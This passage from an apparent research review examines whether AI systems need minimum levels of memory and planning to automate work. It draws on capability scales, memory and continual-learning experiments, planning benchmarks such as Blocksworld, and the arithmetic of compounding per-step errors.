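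These arguments are stronger as objections to calling a system generally intelligent than as reasons to expect small effects. An employer who needs last month's client notes may not care whether they came from the model's weights or from a file. A workaround that supplies what a two-hour job needs gives the system enough memory for that job. The claim that the workaround breaks down over weeks matters more for economic impact, but Hendrycks and colleagues assert it without an experiment.

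### A five-level scale for memory and learning

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI on nine scales, including one for knowledge, learning and memory. On this scale, level 1 systems store and retrieve structured records, and level 2 systems search loosely organised information. Level 3 systems generalise from very large training sets but cannot learn in real time. Level 4 systems learn step by step by interacting with the world, and level 5 systems combine different kinds of memory with human-like flexibility.

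The beta version puts most current AI, including large language models, at level 3. This rating is based on what each system's design allows it to store, retrieve and learn, not on tests of how well it does so. The OECD describes quantitative measures that researchers could develop to test this performance.

The scale also links each level to kinds of work. Level 3 is enough for writing stories, summarising information and programming. The scale places household tasks and supporting elderly people at level 4, and scientific research and arguing legal cases at level 5. These levels seem to be minimums that vary by job, which is more plausible than a single minimum for all work. But they rest on expert judgement about what the work involves, and some seem too strict. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved open mathematical problems. If it is still a level 3 system, this suggests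 that at least part of scientific research does not need level 5 memory.

A separate OECD scale for problem solving shows that an AI system's planning can come from a program other than its language model. Older planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that satisfies formal rules, are better than people at well-defined logistics problems. Language models can accept problems described in everyday words, but the OECD calls them brittle at problem solving. If a problem can be written as formal rules, a system could use the language model to translate the request into those rules and the older program to make the plan.

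### Profiles of six models

Prunty and four colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, set out to compare AI abilities with what workers say their jobs require. The consultancy Accenture supported their August 2026 report, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*.

The researchers began with 18 abilities and wrote a rubric for each that rates how much of the ability a task needs, from 0 (none) to 5 (a very high level). They collected test items from 22 existing benchmarks and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, apply the rubrics to every item. Six models from Google and OpenAI answered the final set of 19,535 items, and the researchers used a statistical method to estimate each model's level on each ability from its right and wrong answers.

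The two raters showed almost no agreement (a correlation of −0.03) on which items demanded more prospective memory, the ability to remember to act at the right moment. Prunty and colleagues therefore dropped prospective memory, along with attention and inhibitory control. They merged the 16 remaining abilities into eight, because abilities that tend to occur together in the same items are hard to measure separately. As a result, the "planning" score also covers procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning, and working memory is part of a broader score for integrating and controlling information.

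| Model | Semantic memory | Episodic memory | Integration and control | Planning and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.25 | 2.67 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.12 | 2.93 | 5.06 | 2.37 |
| o4-mini | 6.34 | 3.23 | 2.92 | 1.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.73 | 2.98 | 2.21 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.17 | 4.51 | 4.19 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.95 | 3.06 | 2.91 | 2.31 |

One unit in the table equals one level on the rubric. Planning had the third-lowest average score of the eight abilities. Only object permanence (knowing that things continue to exist out of sight) and reasoning about how to bring about an outcome scored lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro had its largest lead in planning, where it scored nearly two levels above the next model.

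The difference between models in planning is better evidence than the low average. A 2 in planning is not strictly comparable with a 6 in semantic memory, because the rubrics do not assume that level 4 on one ability is as hard as level 4 on another. Two models' planning scores can be compared, although they depend on a narrow range of items. Of the items that required any planning, 89% were at level 1 or 2, and almost none were at level 4. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their tests under-represent long-horizon planning, the kind needed to manage a project for a month.

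Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, had the lowest estimate for episodic memory, although the uncertainty is too large to separate it from most of the others. These results provide no evidence about persistent memory, such as remembering last week's meeting, because the models answered separate, mostly text-based questions without any stored files. At most, they had to recall events described in the question.

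### What workers said their jobs need

To profile the jobs, Prunty and colleagues surveyed workers in fields from warehousing to programming. They kept 410 of the 539 responses, those that were complete, not rushed, and from workers who scored adequately on a quiz about the abilities. Each worker picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, decision making and building rapport. For each activity, the worker imagined equipping a robot helper, chose the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among them.

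Planning, language, and semantic, working and procedural memory received the most points in nearly every activity. The pattern was similar across all six job domains, with an average correlation of 0.63 between them. The domains differed mainly in other abilities. Hospitality and sales workers, for instance, gave more points to understanding other people's thoughts and feelings.

Workers treated planning as part of most activities, though few named long-term planning as a main activity. Long-term planning averaged 0.47 on a scale where a first choice counts as 5 and an unselected activity as 0, compared with 2.04 for problem solving. Poor planning may therefore weaken a system at every step of a job, which in the economic models can be far worse than one weak step that a person takes over.

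The survey depends on workers noticing which abilities they use, but many mental processes are automatic. Few workers chose object permanence, probably because people don't think about it while working. Some averages also come from small groups, such as the roughly 20 people who rated coding.

Workers gave about 7 of every 100 points to two abilities that Prunty and colleagues later dropped. One was prospective memory, so the comparison between AI and jobs leaves out one of the kinds of memory most relevant to continuing work over time.

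### Letting strengths offset weaknesses

To estimate how suitable a model is for an activity, Prunty and colleagues combine its abilities using a weighted power mean:

*S* = (*w*₁ × θ₁^*p* + *w*₂ × θ₂^*p* + … + *w*ₙ × θₙ^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Each *w* is an ability's share of the workers' points, and each θ is the model's level on that ability, converted from the logarithmic scale in the table above by θ = *e*^score. The formula resembles the one Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, with abilities in place of tasks. At *p* = 1 it is an ordinary weighted average, so a strength can offset a weakness. At *p* = 0 it is a geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the level of the weakest ability.

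Suppose an activity requires only semantic memory and planning, and requires them equally. The table shows how suitable GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro would be under each rule, with the results converted back to the logarithmic scale.

| Rule | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 5.04 | 5.68 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 2.88 | 5.25 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0.72 | 4.82 |
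| Weakest ability only | 0.03 | 4.25 |

GPT-4o mini's near-zero planning score hardly affects its result under the first rule but makes it very poor under the last. Prunty and colleagues leave the choice of *p* to whoever is deciding where to use AI, and set it to 0 by default. With that setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable model for all 18 activities, and it stayed first for 17 of them when they varied *p* from −2 to 2.

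That stability is less informative than it looks, because the suitability scores are calculated from the ability scores and the workers' points, and nobody checked them against work the models had done. The calculation guarantees that a model with high scores on the abilities workers value will come first. The results cannot show that its planning made it more useful, or which value of *p* describes real work.

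The report uses a different rule to infer the abilities from the test answers in the first place. For each ability an item needs, the model's margin *m* is its score minus the level the item demands. The rule then combines the margins into *z*, and *z* determines the chance of a correct answer:

*z* = −(1/τ) × ln[(*e*^(−τ*m*₁) + … + *e*^(−τ*m*ₙ))/*n*], with chance = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

When τ is close to 0, *z* is the average margin, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one, but as τ becomes very large, *z* approaches the smallest margin. Suppose an item demands level 2 of both semantic memory and planning, and a model scores 6 on memory and 2 on planning. Leaving out a constant that adjusts for overall difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 88% using the average margin, 50% using the smallest margin, and 66% at τ = 1, the value in the report.

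The value τ = 1 came from a simulation, so it does not show that weak abilities hold models back. Prunty and colleagues invented 20 agents with known abilities, generated answers for them, and checked how well their method recovered the original profiles. For the ability it recovered worst, the correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.76 at τ = 1 and 0.61 when they averaged the margins. They generated and analysed each set of answers with the same rule, so the simulation shows which rule makes profiles easiest to measure. They leave it to future work to test whether performance on real tasks follows the rule.

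### From importance to a minimum

The two halves of the Cambridge report can't be combined to show that AI falls short of the planning ability that jobs require, because the workers rated how important planning is, not how much of it their work demands. A receptionist may use memory all day without needing an unusually good one, while an engineer may rarely need spatial reasoning but need it at a very high level when they do. Prunty and colleagues make this distinction, and describe their scores as comparative because the scores do not give the probability that a system will succeed.

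The formulas also contain no minimum ability level. Even when suitability depends only on the weakest ability, it rises smoothly as that ability improves. Setting a minimum would require knowing the level each task needs, which the survey did not collect.

The profiles also describe models without scaffolds. Prunty and colleagues note that companies increasingly use AI with external memory, planning modules and other tools that make up for the model's limitations. For example, a program that tracks changes in the background can supply object permanence. So even if GPT-4o mini scores low on planning, a system built around it, or the person using it, may still plan adequately.

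A machine may do a job using different abilities from a person's. Prunty and colleagues give the example of coding, where people rely heavily on planning and procedural memory but AI often succeeds by matching statistical patterns. A minimum level of planning and memory based on how programmers work might exclude a model that writes good code. Requirements based on human work could also admit a model that fails because it lacks an ability so basic that no worker thought to mention it.

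Prunty and colleagues propose rating workplace tasks with the same rubrics they used for the test items, which would put the demands of a job and the abilities of a model on one scale. They also propose comparing the resulting predictions with what happens when organisations use the systems. If systems below a task's rated level of planning usually failed at it, and similar systems above that level usually succeeded, that would be good evidence that the task requires a minimum level of planning.

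## Experiments on memory

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new memories, but that score covers only the model itself. Software or the model's own notes can supply some of what it lacks. In 2026, several research groups changed only an AI agent's memory and measured the difference. The gains ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points, depending mainly on whether the task needed information the agent could no longer see. None of the experiments found a general minimum for how much memory an agent needs.

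### Four ways to keep a correction

Suppose an AI assistant drafts an invoice in week one and a supervisor corrects it, explaining that this client pays in euros except for travel costs, which stay in pounds. In week six, the assistant has to draft the client's next invoice.

The correction can stay in the context window. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it can draw on every token in the window when it produces a new one. The supervisor's exact words remain available, including the exception. But the window has limited room. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that what a person reads and thinks at work comes to about 100,000 tokens a day. At that rate, a window of one million tokens is full after ten working days, and reaching the end of week six would take about three million. An assistant that records its screen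 at two images a second, with 250 tokens per image, would fill a million-token window in about half an hour. Long windows also cost more to run, and Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window for that reason.

Retrieval keeps the correction outside the model, in a searchable store. When the supervisor asks for the new invoice, software adds the best matches to the context window. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Claude's memory of its users as working this way, with information from chats kept in a separate database that the model can consult like an attached file. A store can hold years of records cheaply and word for word, but the model receives only what the search returns. If the search ranks ten old invoices above the correction, the assistant bills in pounds and has no sign that anything is missing.

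The model can also write notes for itself. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, describes a system in which the model ends each task by writing short memories, which software loads into every later session, and longer documentation, which the model can open when needed. The short memory might be "invoice this client in euros", with the exception for travel in the documentation. In the essay's example, half of a million-token window is free for memories and the model adds 10,000 tokens a day, so the space lasts 50 days and the invoicing note is still there in week six. The figures are invented, and the essay describes them as close to a worst case. Choosing what to write is hard because the model has to predict what information a new session will lack and how the note will be interpreted there. If the note omits the exception and the model never opens the documentation, it will get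 the travel costs wrong.

Finally, a developer can train the correction into the model's weights, which makes the right invoice a more likely output without a reminder. But the same weights hold everything else the model knows, so new training can overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists three defences: replaying old data during the new training, limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, and adding capacity for new skills. A popular technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to Transformer, it works for small updates but not for larger changes in skill. A single correction also gives the model very little to learn from, so it might start billing every client in euros.

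Changing the weights for each customer also raises running costs, because providers save money by processing thousands of requests together on one set of weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), estimates that serving one person a full set of personal weights could be at least 100 times less efficient. A large company with enough traffic could avoid most of the extra cost, and small add-ons such as LoRA might avoid it as well.

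### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Patel argues that AI will have limited effects on office work until it has continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release. Patel (2025) estimated that if AI progress had stopped that June, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel starts from the claim that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to a firm. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and each day's work involves about a hundred such judgements, so training a model for each one would cost more than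 it saved.

People, however, acquire this knowledge through practice and correction. Patel's video editors improved by noticing what appealed to the audience and what interested him. He compares this to a child learning the saxophone by blowing, listening and adjusting. He argues that nobody would learn to play if each child had one attempt and then left written instructions for the next.

Models learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's paragraph and told it what was wrong, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summarizing the session only partly solved this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes reverse an improvement it had worked out with him because its summary had left out the reason for the change. Patel concluded that AI could do many parts of a job but could not work as an employee,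 and he kept paying a person to tidy his transcripts.

Even if every step is right, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than Morris and colleagues claim. It supports a minimum level of memory for replacing nearly all office workers, but not for changing office work a great deal. Patel's estimate is consistent with a loss of, say, 20% of white-collar employment, which would be a very large effect.

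Patel also rejects slow adoption as the reason firms make limited use of AI. Skilled immigrants fit into the economy quickly, Patel argues, and an AI that learned as they do would fit in even faster. But this does not show that memory is the missing ability, since the systems might also see limited use because they plan badly or make too many mistakes.

### Objections to the argument

In a comment on Patel's June essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that large-scale automation of office work would need further progress but doubted that learning on the job was the usual obstacle. Software agents then could not match people given three hours for a task, and Greenblatt thought they mostly failed because they were confused or bad at acting independently. Three hours is too short for a person to learn much about how a firm works, so a lack of memory is unlikely to explain most of that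 gap. The three-hour figure is now out of date. Memory may matter more once systems can handle an afternoon's work, because more of the remaining failures could come from tasks that depend on what happened weeks ago.

Greenblatt also disputed the contrast between human and machine learning. He suggested that people learn at work mainly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which resembles the reinforcement learning that developers already use to train models. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples, but these are differences of degree. He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job. If that happened, systems that can learn on the job, but less well than the best people, would produce one of the largest effects anyone has predicted from AI.

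Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, took a stronger position in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He argued that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress, because larger and better systems will eventually behave as if they learned the way people do. His forecast is only as good as the evidence that context windows, retrieval and notes keep improving.

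*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a company can store what an assistant needs to know in notes and documentation, which each new model can inherit and tidy. It says notes have worked poorly so far because writing them is hard and developers have not trained models enough to do it. The essay proposes training this skill directly by having one copy of the model write notes for a second copy and rewarding the notes according to how well the second copy does. It does not report a test of the idea.

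The saxophone analogy doesn't fit much of this knowledge well. Nobody can write down how to produce a good tone, but the rule about euros and travel costs can be stated in one sentence. An editor's sense of what viewers will enjoy falls between the two. Patel's argument is therefore more convincing for jobs that depend on tacit skill than for those that depend on many small facts. Greenblatt thought AI could probably learn even Patel's podcasting tasks with some simple additional training, though nobody had yet turned that training into an easy-to-use product.

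### How far longer contexts could go

Epoch AI argues for putting the whole history of the work into the context window. Ten million tokens would hold about six hours of screen recordings, and ten billion would hold about eight months. If text and audio are enough, around 40 million tokens might cover several months of experience. Context windows had been growing thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a million-token window would reach 40 million in little more than a year.

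Advertised context windows have not kept growing at that pace. Transformer reported in early 2026 that several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, by then an old model, had already reached two million.

Models also don't always use a large context window well. Epoch AI acknowledges that they can become incoherent long before the window is full, including in simulated businesses, and can dwell so much on earlier mistakes that users prefer to start again. One possible reason is that performance drops when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Patel quotes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes further evidence from Recursive Language Models, a method in which the model searches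 a long text with a small program and calls itself on the pieces instead of taking in everything at once. This gave better answers even when the text would have fitted in the window, although it took several times as long.

Patel accepts that six months of work might one day fit in a context window but thinks this would still fall short. He argues that people compress their experience, which helps them apply it to new cases, and that a store that grows with every user becomes too expensive. His point about cost is plausible, but experiments are needed to test whether a model that can consult a complete record generalises less well than one trained on it.

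### Patel's 2026 position and the products on sale

By August 2026 Patel was arguing specifically against relying on notes as memory. He does not think AI can do whole jobs as competently as people if it is "forced to just write Markdown files from session to session" (Markdown is a simple text format). The essay extends the saxophone example to an endless line of beginners who each read the notes left by those before them, but it offers no evidence from workplaces.

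He had already changed his view of thresholds. In June 2025 he expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models once developers solved continual learning. That December he predicted gradual improvement, with a first version of continual learning in 2026 and a human-level version perhaps five to ten years later. He also expected diminishing returns, because the thousandth AI consultant put to work would learn fewer new things than the first few.

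The August essay does not mention such a version and still discusses continual learning as a future development. Widely used products store memory as text. Claude and ChatGPT save memories about their users, and the programming agents Claude Code and Codex summarise long sessions. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA, but this requires deliberate training, which ordinary corrections do not trigger.

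Google's experimental Titans design has a small module that updates its own weights while the model runs. Google's Nested Learning method lets different parts of a model change at different speeds. Hope, the prototype for Nested Learning, had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less".

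If weights begin to change during use, safety testing will have to change too. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections, because the model in use would no longer be the one tested before release. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, adds that many methods for aligning models assume a single fixed model. Notes are less of a problem, since a supervisor can read and delete them.

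### Improvement with repeated work

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI systems improve as they repeat similar work. It covers six areas, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The table names are deliberately obscure, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The system can send up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the system has learned is no longer true.

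Every system did the work both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start on each problem. The gain from experience is

(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/(*r*ₘ − *r*₀)

where *r*₁ is the average score with experience, *r*₀ the score without it, and *r*ₘ the maximum. A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of 1, has a gain of 25%. The table shows the average gains, with 95% confidence intervals, for three models that the researchers tested with more than one kind of memory.

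| Model | Full history in context | Retrieval (Mem0) | Model's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | not tested | 18.2% ± 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | not tested | 9.4% ± 3.0 |

Sonnet's 25.4% was the best result of any system, but it still missed about three quarters of the possible improvement. Keeping the full history beat notes with Sonnet and GPT-5.4 but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and retrieval with Mem0, a commercial memory product, did as well as the full history on this measure. A system called ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost more than three times as much as keeping the full history. These results partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems.

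Stronger models did not reliably learn more. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained 16.4% when given its full history. Learning from experience therefore seems partly separate from general ability, as the claim by Morris and colleagues requires.

The gains also varied greatly between tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet gained 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database, but no system learned much from a series of disease studies, apparently because of misleading correlations. Accumulated experience often hurt performance, because systems held on to early mistakes or to facts that were no longer true. An assistant that remembers the rule about euros can likewise keep applying it after the client's contract changes in week four.

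When conditions changed, Sonnet with notes did carry over more of what it had learned earlier, but systems with the full history adapted faster. The week-six invoice depends more on carrying knowledge over, so the best system overall might not be the best for that job.

Asawa and colleagues chose tasks in which earlier experience should help. Their results are good evidence of how well systems use experience, but not of how much ordinary work depends on it. The sequences also contain only tens of problems, and none of the tested systems updates its weights.

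### Recall after a session ends

Memory tools have much larger effects in tests where the agent is cut off from its earlier work. *AstroMemBench* (2026) tests agents that operate spacecraft, using the same 2,240 cases in each comparison. The basic agent had a context window of 262,000 tokens. While its session remained open, adding retrieval raised its score by 5.5 points and Mem0 raised it by 4.4. After a restart, when the agent could no longer see the earlier session, retrieval raised the score by 38.3 points and Mem0 raised it by 54.6.

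The two memory systems showed no statistically significant difference before the restart, but Mem0 led by about 16 points afterwards. A single-session test would therefore not have shown which system was more likely to preserve the correction from week one.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a similar result from another benchmark, MemoryArena. Agents with an active memory system completed more than 80% of tasks that depended on earlier sessions, while agents with only a long context completed roughly 45%. Asawa and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their problem sequences were short enough for the full history to work well, which may explain part of the difference.

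Experiments on robots can separate the ability to remember what to do from the ability to do it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested 202 chains of tasks in which the right choice depended on earlier information, and reused the same recorded movements with and without memory. The success rate rose from 39.1% without memory to 74.3% with accurate records. With those records, the system always chose correctly, so all remaining failures came from its movements.

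The figures imply that the robot chose correctly about 53% of the time without memory, since 0.53 × 0.743 is about 0.39. The two rates multiply as in Kremer's model of production, partly because the experiment held the movements constant. Perfect movement without memory would have raised success only to about 53%, while perfect memory could not raise it above 74.3%. Lack of memory limited success more than poor movement did in this experiment, but the robot still succeeded in more than a third of cases without memory.

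The researchers had supplied those records in a usable form. Memory banks that the systems learned to build themselves produced no gain that met the study's criteria, and one reduced success. People or carefully designed software may therefore be able to supply memory that a system cannot yet create reliably.

### Tasks where memory makes little difference

*Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested a robot system on 16 tasks, sorted in advance by whether they should need memory, with 50 matched attempts at each. Removing the system's ability to decide when to consult its memory reduced average success from 67.4% to 55.5%. Success fell by 17.2 percentage points on the ten tasks that involved notes but by only 3.0 on the other six. Because the researchers had classified the tasks beforehand, this is strong evidence that the need for memory depends on the kind of task.

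In software repair, memory of earlier repairs made almost no difference to how many tasks coding agents solved. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) compared agents using several memory systems with an agent that had none. On average, the agents with memory solved 17 to 20 tasks that the agent without memory failed, and failed 15 to 21 that it solved. Two runs of the agent without memory differed from each other by about 18 tasks in each direction, so these differences were about what chance would produce. Memory often helped the agent during a task, but in 68% of those cases the agent without memory had solved the same task in all four of its runs.

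One plausible explanation is that a codebase is already a record of past work. Asawa told Snorkel AI, a company that worked on the benchmark, that coding agents explore the same code again in every new session, whereas a person builds a mental picture of it after one or two tasks. The repetition wastes time and money, but the agent can still finish the job. A supervisor's spoken correction about an invoice leaves no record unless someone writes it down.

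The benefit of memory also depends on the surrounding software. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), working memory made little difference to a model's success when it worked through a separate robot-control system. When the model controlled the robot directly, it stopped early in all ten attempts at one task without working memory and in five of ten with it. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) found that adding Mem0 to a Claude Sonnet agent improved its average performance across several kinds of work but did not help with airline tasks.

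### A threshold or a gradual gain

On a single task, memory can be all or nothing, because the assistant either has the rule about euros when it drafts the invoice or it doesn't. In *Beyond Success Rate*, systems that had only the first fact in each chain did no better than systems with no memory, while systems with complete records made no wrong choices. This is the closest any of the experiments comes to a threshold, but it concerns having the right information rather than a certain amount of memory.

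Across many tasks, performance seems to decline gradually as memory is lost. *RoboMME-Interference* (2026) placed unrelated sessions between the one a robot needed to remember and the test. The best system succeeded in 45.3% of attempts with no unrelated sessions in between. Its success rate fell steadily by about 26 points as more were added, to only slightly above that of the same robot with no history. This suggests that, for the accounts assistant, processing other clients' invoices for five weeks could matter as much as the passage of time.

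The same study shows why a single measure of memory could mislead. Three systems stored history in the same form but fed it to the robot's control model in different ways. One succeeded in 45.3% of attempts, and the other two in about 27%.

More memory can also make a system perform worse. *BrainMem* (2026) varied how many recent items a household robot's planner kept in working memory. The robot succeeded 72% of the time with one item, 82% with three or five, and 76% with eight. These four results suggest that working memory has a best size, rather than a minimum below which the robot is useless.

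These experiments measured success on test tasks, mostly over short periods, and none measured an effect on jobs or output. If a firm must choose either a worker or an AI, a small improvement in the AI could change that choice, but the experiments provide no evidence that the AI's performance would jump at that point.

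## Experiments on planning and long tasks

An agent that remembers everything can still fail at a long task if it plans or executes poorly, and researchers have tested planning and execution separately. When the rules are complete and nothing unexpected happens, the best language models of 2026 plan about as well as specialised planning programs. Long tasks remain harder, partly because a small chance of error at each step adds up over many steps. Long tasks also require memory, expertise and recovery from mistakes, so failing at one is weak evidence of poor planning.

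### Rearranging blocks

In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the task is to rearrange blocks on a table. A hand can hold one block at a time and lift only a block with nothing on top. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Someone who clears A and puts it straight on B has built part of the tower, but must then take it apart to get B onto C. The right plan is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. A program can check any answer by applying the moves one at a time.

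Researchers often test language models on PlanBench, a collection of planning problems that includes Blocksworld. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and that their shortest solutions take at most 16 steps. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but disguises the names, so a model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks should do worse on it.

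Early language models did badly even on these small problems, and some solved none of the problems with disguised names. Several studies concluded that such models could not plan, and asking the models to write out their reasoning did not change that conclusion.

Corrêa and colleagues then generated 360 new and much harder problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools. The table shows how many problems each model solved with ordinary names and with random strings replacing those names.

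| Model or program | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won one track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, works only from the formal rules, so names don't affect its results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems without the ordinary names, which suggests that it was mostly working from the rules too. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, and practice on similar problems in training may have helped with those. But on the four kinds it never recognised, it solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under the ordinary names.

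The model's planning was uneven. It solved 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the planning program Scorpion Maidu solved 31. On the 45 problems about making sandwiches, the model solved 44 and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. The language models also needed large clusters of specialised chips, whereas the planning programs typically needed seconds on one processor core.

These results make it hard to argue that language models in general cannot plan. They are consistent with the Cambridge profiles, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had by far the highest planning score, and they suggest that the low average across those six models is a poor guide to the best one. However, every rule in these problems is given in advance, any valid plan counts as correct, and, as in the trip-planning task that GPT-5 passed, the model never has to revise its plan.

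### Adding a planner to the same model

If poor planning limits a system, adding a better planner to the same model should help. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested this by comparing models working alone with the same models inside a pipeline built around PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. The test used four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them with disguised content.

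The pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 74.7% to 89.7%. GPT-5.4 also improved substantially, reaching 100% on three of the four sets. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded about 97% of the time with or without the pipeline. The standard deviation of GPT-5-mini's success rate across the four sets fell from 23.2 percentage points to 1.6, so the pipeline seems to have helped that model most on the sets where it had done worst.

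This is good evidence that software can supply planning that a model lacks, at least for problems that fit a formal language. It also suggests that the benefit shrinks when the model already plans well. But the smaller models already solved about three quarters of the problems, so the experiment measured an improvement in fairly capable planners, not the difference between systems that could plan and systems that could not.

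### Following a plan without having to make one

A test of execution has to remove the need for planning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a task that resembles simple bookkeeping. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The words it is given serve as the plan, so the model never has to decide what to do next.

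In the basic version, the models answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge or planning.

Mistakes also became more likely as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the history that the models could see. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect they call "self-conditioning". Keeping a complete record of the work helped in several of the memory experiments, but it can make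 execution worse if the record contains errors.

Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, and they could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without written reasoning, while R1, a version trained to reason, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Adding numbers is much simpler than office work, so these figures don't mean that GPT-5 could complete an office project of 2,100 steps.

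These findings help explain an earlier dispute. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models eventually fail as a puzzle gets longer, and argued that the models' reasoning was partly an illusion. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models followed a correct plan for many steps before failing, so they probably had the right plan but made a mistake in carrying it out.

### How small error rates add up

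If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. The number of steps at which that chance falls to *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

The table gives approximate results for success rates of 50% and 80%.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
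| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An improvement in accuracy on each step from 0.99 to 0.999 would look tiny on a test of single steps, but it allows a system to complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing. They add that further investment in larger models may be worthwhile if an agent's economic value depends on the length of the tasks it can complete.

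Under this formula, a gradual improvement in accuracy can look like a threshold. On a job of 200 steps, the chance of finishing is 13% at an accuracy of 0.99 per step, 37% at 0.995 and 82% at 0.999. A firm might reject the system at 0.99 and adopt it at 0.999, even though its abilities improved gradually. On a job of 20 steps, a system with 0.99 accuracy would finish 82% of the time. The required accuracy therefore depends on how long the job is and how often someone checks the work, as in economists' models of AI chains in firms.

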